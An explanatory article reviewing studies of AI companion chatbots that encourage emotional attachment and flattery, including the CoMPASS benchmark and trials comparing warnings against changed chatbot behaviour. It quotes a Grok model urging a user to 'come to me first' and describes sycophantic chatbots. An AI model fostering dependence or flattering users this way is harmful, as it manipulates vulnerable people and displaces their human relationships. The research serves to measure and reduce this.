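Many users take the lead in a relationship with a chatbot, so the chatbot's response also matters. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this and applies it to eight models that consumers could use for free as of April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played four characters, including a widowed retiree and a student who lives alone. Over up to 12 turns, each character increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, declared affection for it, relied on it in place of other people, or did all three. In a control version, the character did none of these.

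Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply from 0 (sets a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). In 800 conversations, Anthropic's models encouraged attachment least, followed by OpenAI's, while Google's and xAI's encouraged it most. One of xAI's Grok models told a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Large and small models from the same company had fairly similar scores, which suggests that the behaviour depends more on how companies train their models than on model size, and that companies can therefore change it.

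The two judges, Claude and GPT-5.2, ranked the models almost identically, but the gaps between models were larger in Claude's scores. The worst model averaged 7.1 times as much encouragement as the best by Claude's scores and 2.4 times by GPT-5.2's. In 50 of 128 comparisons, the pressure had a significant effect according to one judge's scores but not the other's. No human rated the replies, and a Claude model both played the users and scored other Claude models and their competitors. Bias in Claude's scoring is unlikely to explain the ranking, because GPT-5.2's was similar, but Singh and colleagues did not test a different model as the user.

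The benchmark also cannot show that setting boundaries weakens attachment. The simulated users had instructions to keep pushing, no matter what the chatbot replied, until they had no realistic way to continue. A real user might feel relieved or hurt by a gentle refusal, or might open another app.

### Can anyone rank warnings against behaviour?

These studies don't directly show whether changing the chatbot's behavior works better than warning the user, because they measured different things. Kirk's trial tracked attachment for a month, while the label experiments mostly measured trust, persuasion and opinions of the chatbot in one sitting.

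The closest comparison suggests that removing flattery affects how understood people feel far more than warning them about it does. None of the banners that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues placed above a flattering chatbot changed this feeling by more than 0.07 standard deviations. In a single-conversation experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that a flattering chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than a neutral one for emotional support, meaning understanding and care. Both teams used versions of GPT-4o and had people discuss situations from their own lives. But the questions and conversations differed, and people who feel less understood in one conversation are not necessarily less dependent on the chatbot.

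An operator could compare the two approaches by randomly giving existing users either their usual companion or a version that no longer flatters them or claims to have feelings, and showing reminders to half of each group. Because everyone counts towards both comparisons, a trial of 1,400 people could reliably detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations from either approach. Detecting a difference of that size between the two effects would require about 2,800. The trial would also show whether reminders work better when the companion's replies do not contradict them.

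### What a colder chatbot costs

A company that makes its chatbot less flattering risks losing users to a competitor that doesn't. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Letting users pick a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to reduce flattery, and the protests over GPT-4o show how strongly some people object when a company picks for them.

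Making a chatbot colder may cost a company less over time, since participants in Kirk's trial came to like the colder versions more and found them about as helpful as the warm ones throughout. But the company benefits from this only if users come back after the first conversation. Companies also commonly train models on people's preferences in short exchanges, when warmth appeals most.

Users can also lose benefits when a chatbot is made less warm. People in Kirk's trial felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale after talking to a relationship-seeking version than to a relationship-avoiding one, though this benefit faded over the month. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others. The trial recruited from the general public, so it provides little evidence about people in crisis. Singh and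 colleagues cite research in which chatbots eased loneliness about as much as human contact. They also cite a study in which some Replika users credited their companion with stopping their suicidal thoughts, although other researchers have raised important caveats about that result.

A chatbot can still be kind without encouraging dependence. *CoMPASS* scores ordinary empathy towards a distressed user as neutral and penalises replies that present the chatbot as a substitute for other people. An operator could likewise keep the sympathy and remove lines like "come to me first". This seems more promising than making the chatbot cold, but Kirk's steering vector changed affection, humour and claims of emotion together, so the trial cannot show how much attachment would remain if only those lines were removed.

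Operators could also change the chatbot's behaviour only for users who show signs of trouble. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. They found at least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the companion's judgement, in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%. They therefore recommend that chatbots respond more strongly as such signs recur and combine. For example, a companion could stay affectionate with a widower who chats for an hour most evenings, but start encouraging him to see his friends once he mentions cancelling on them to talk to it.
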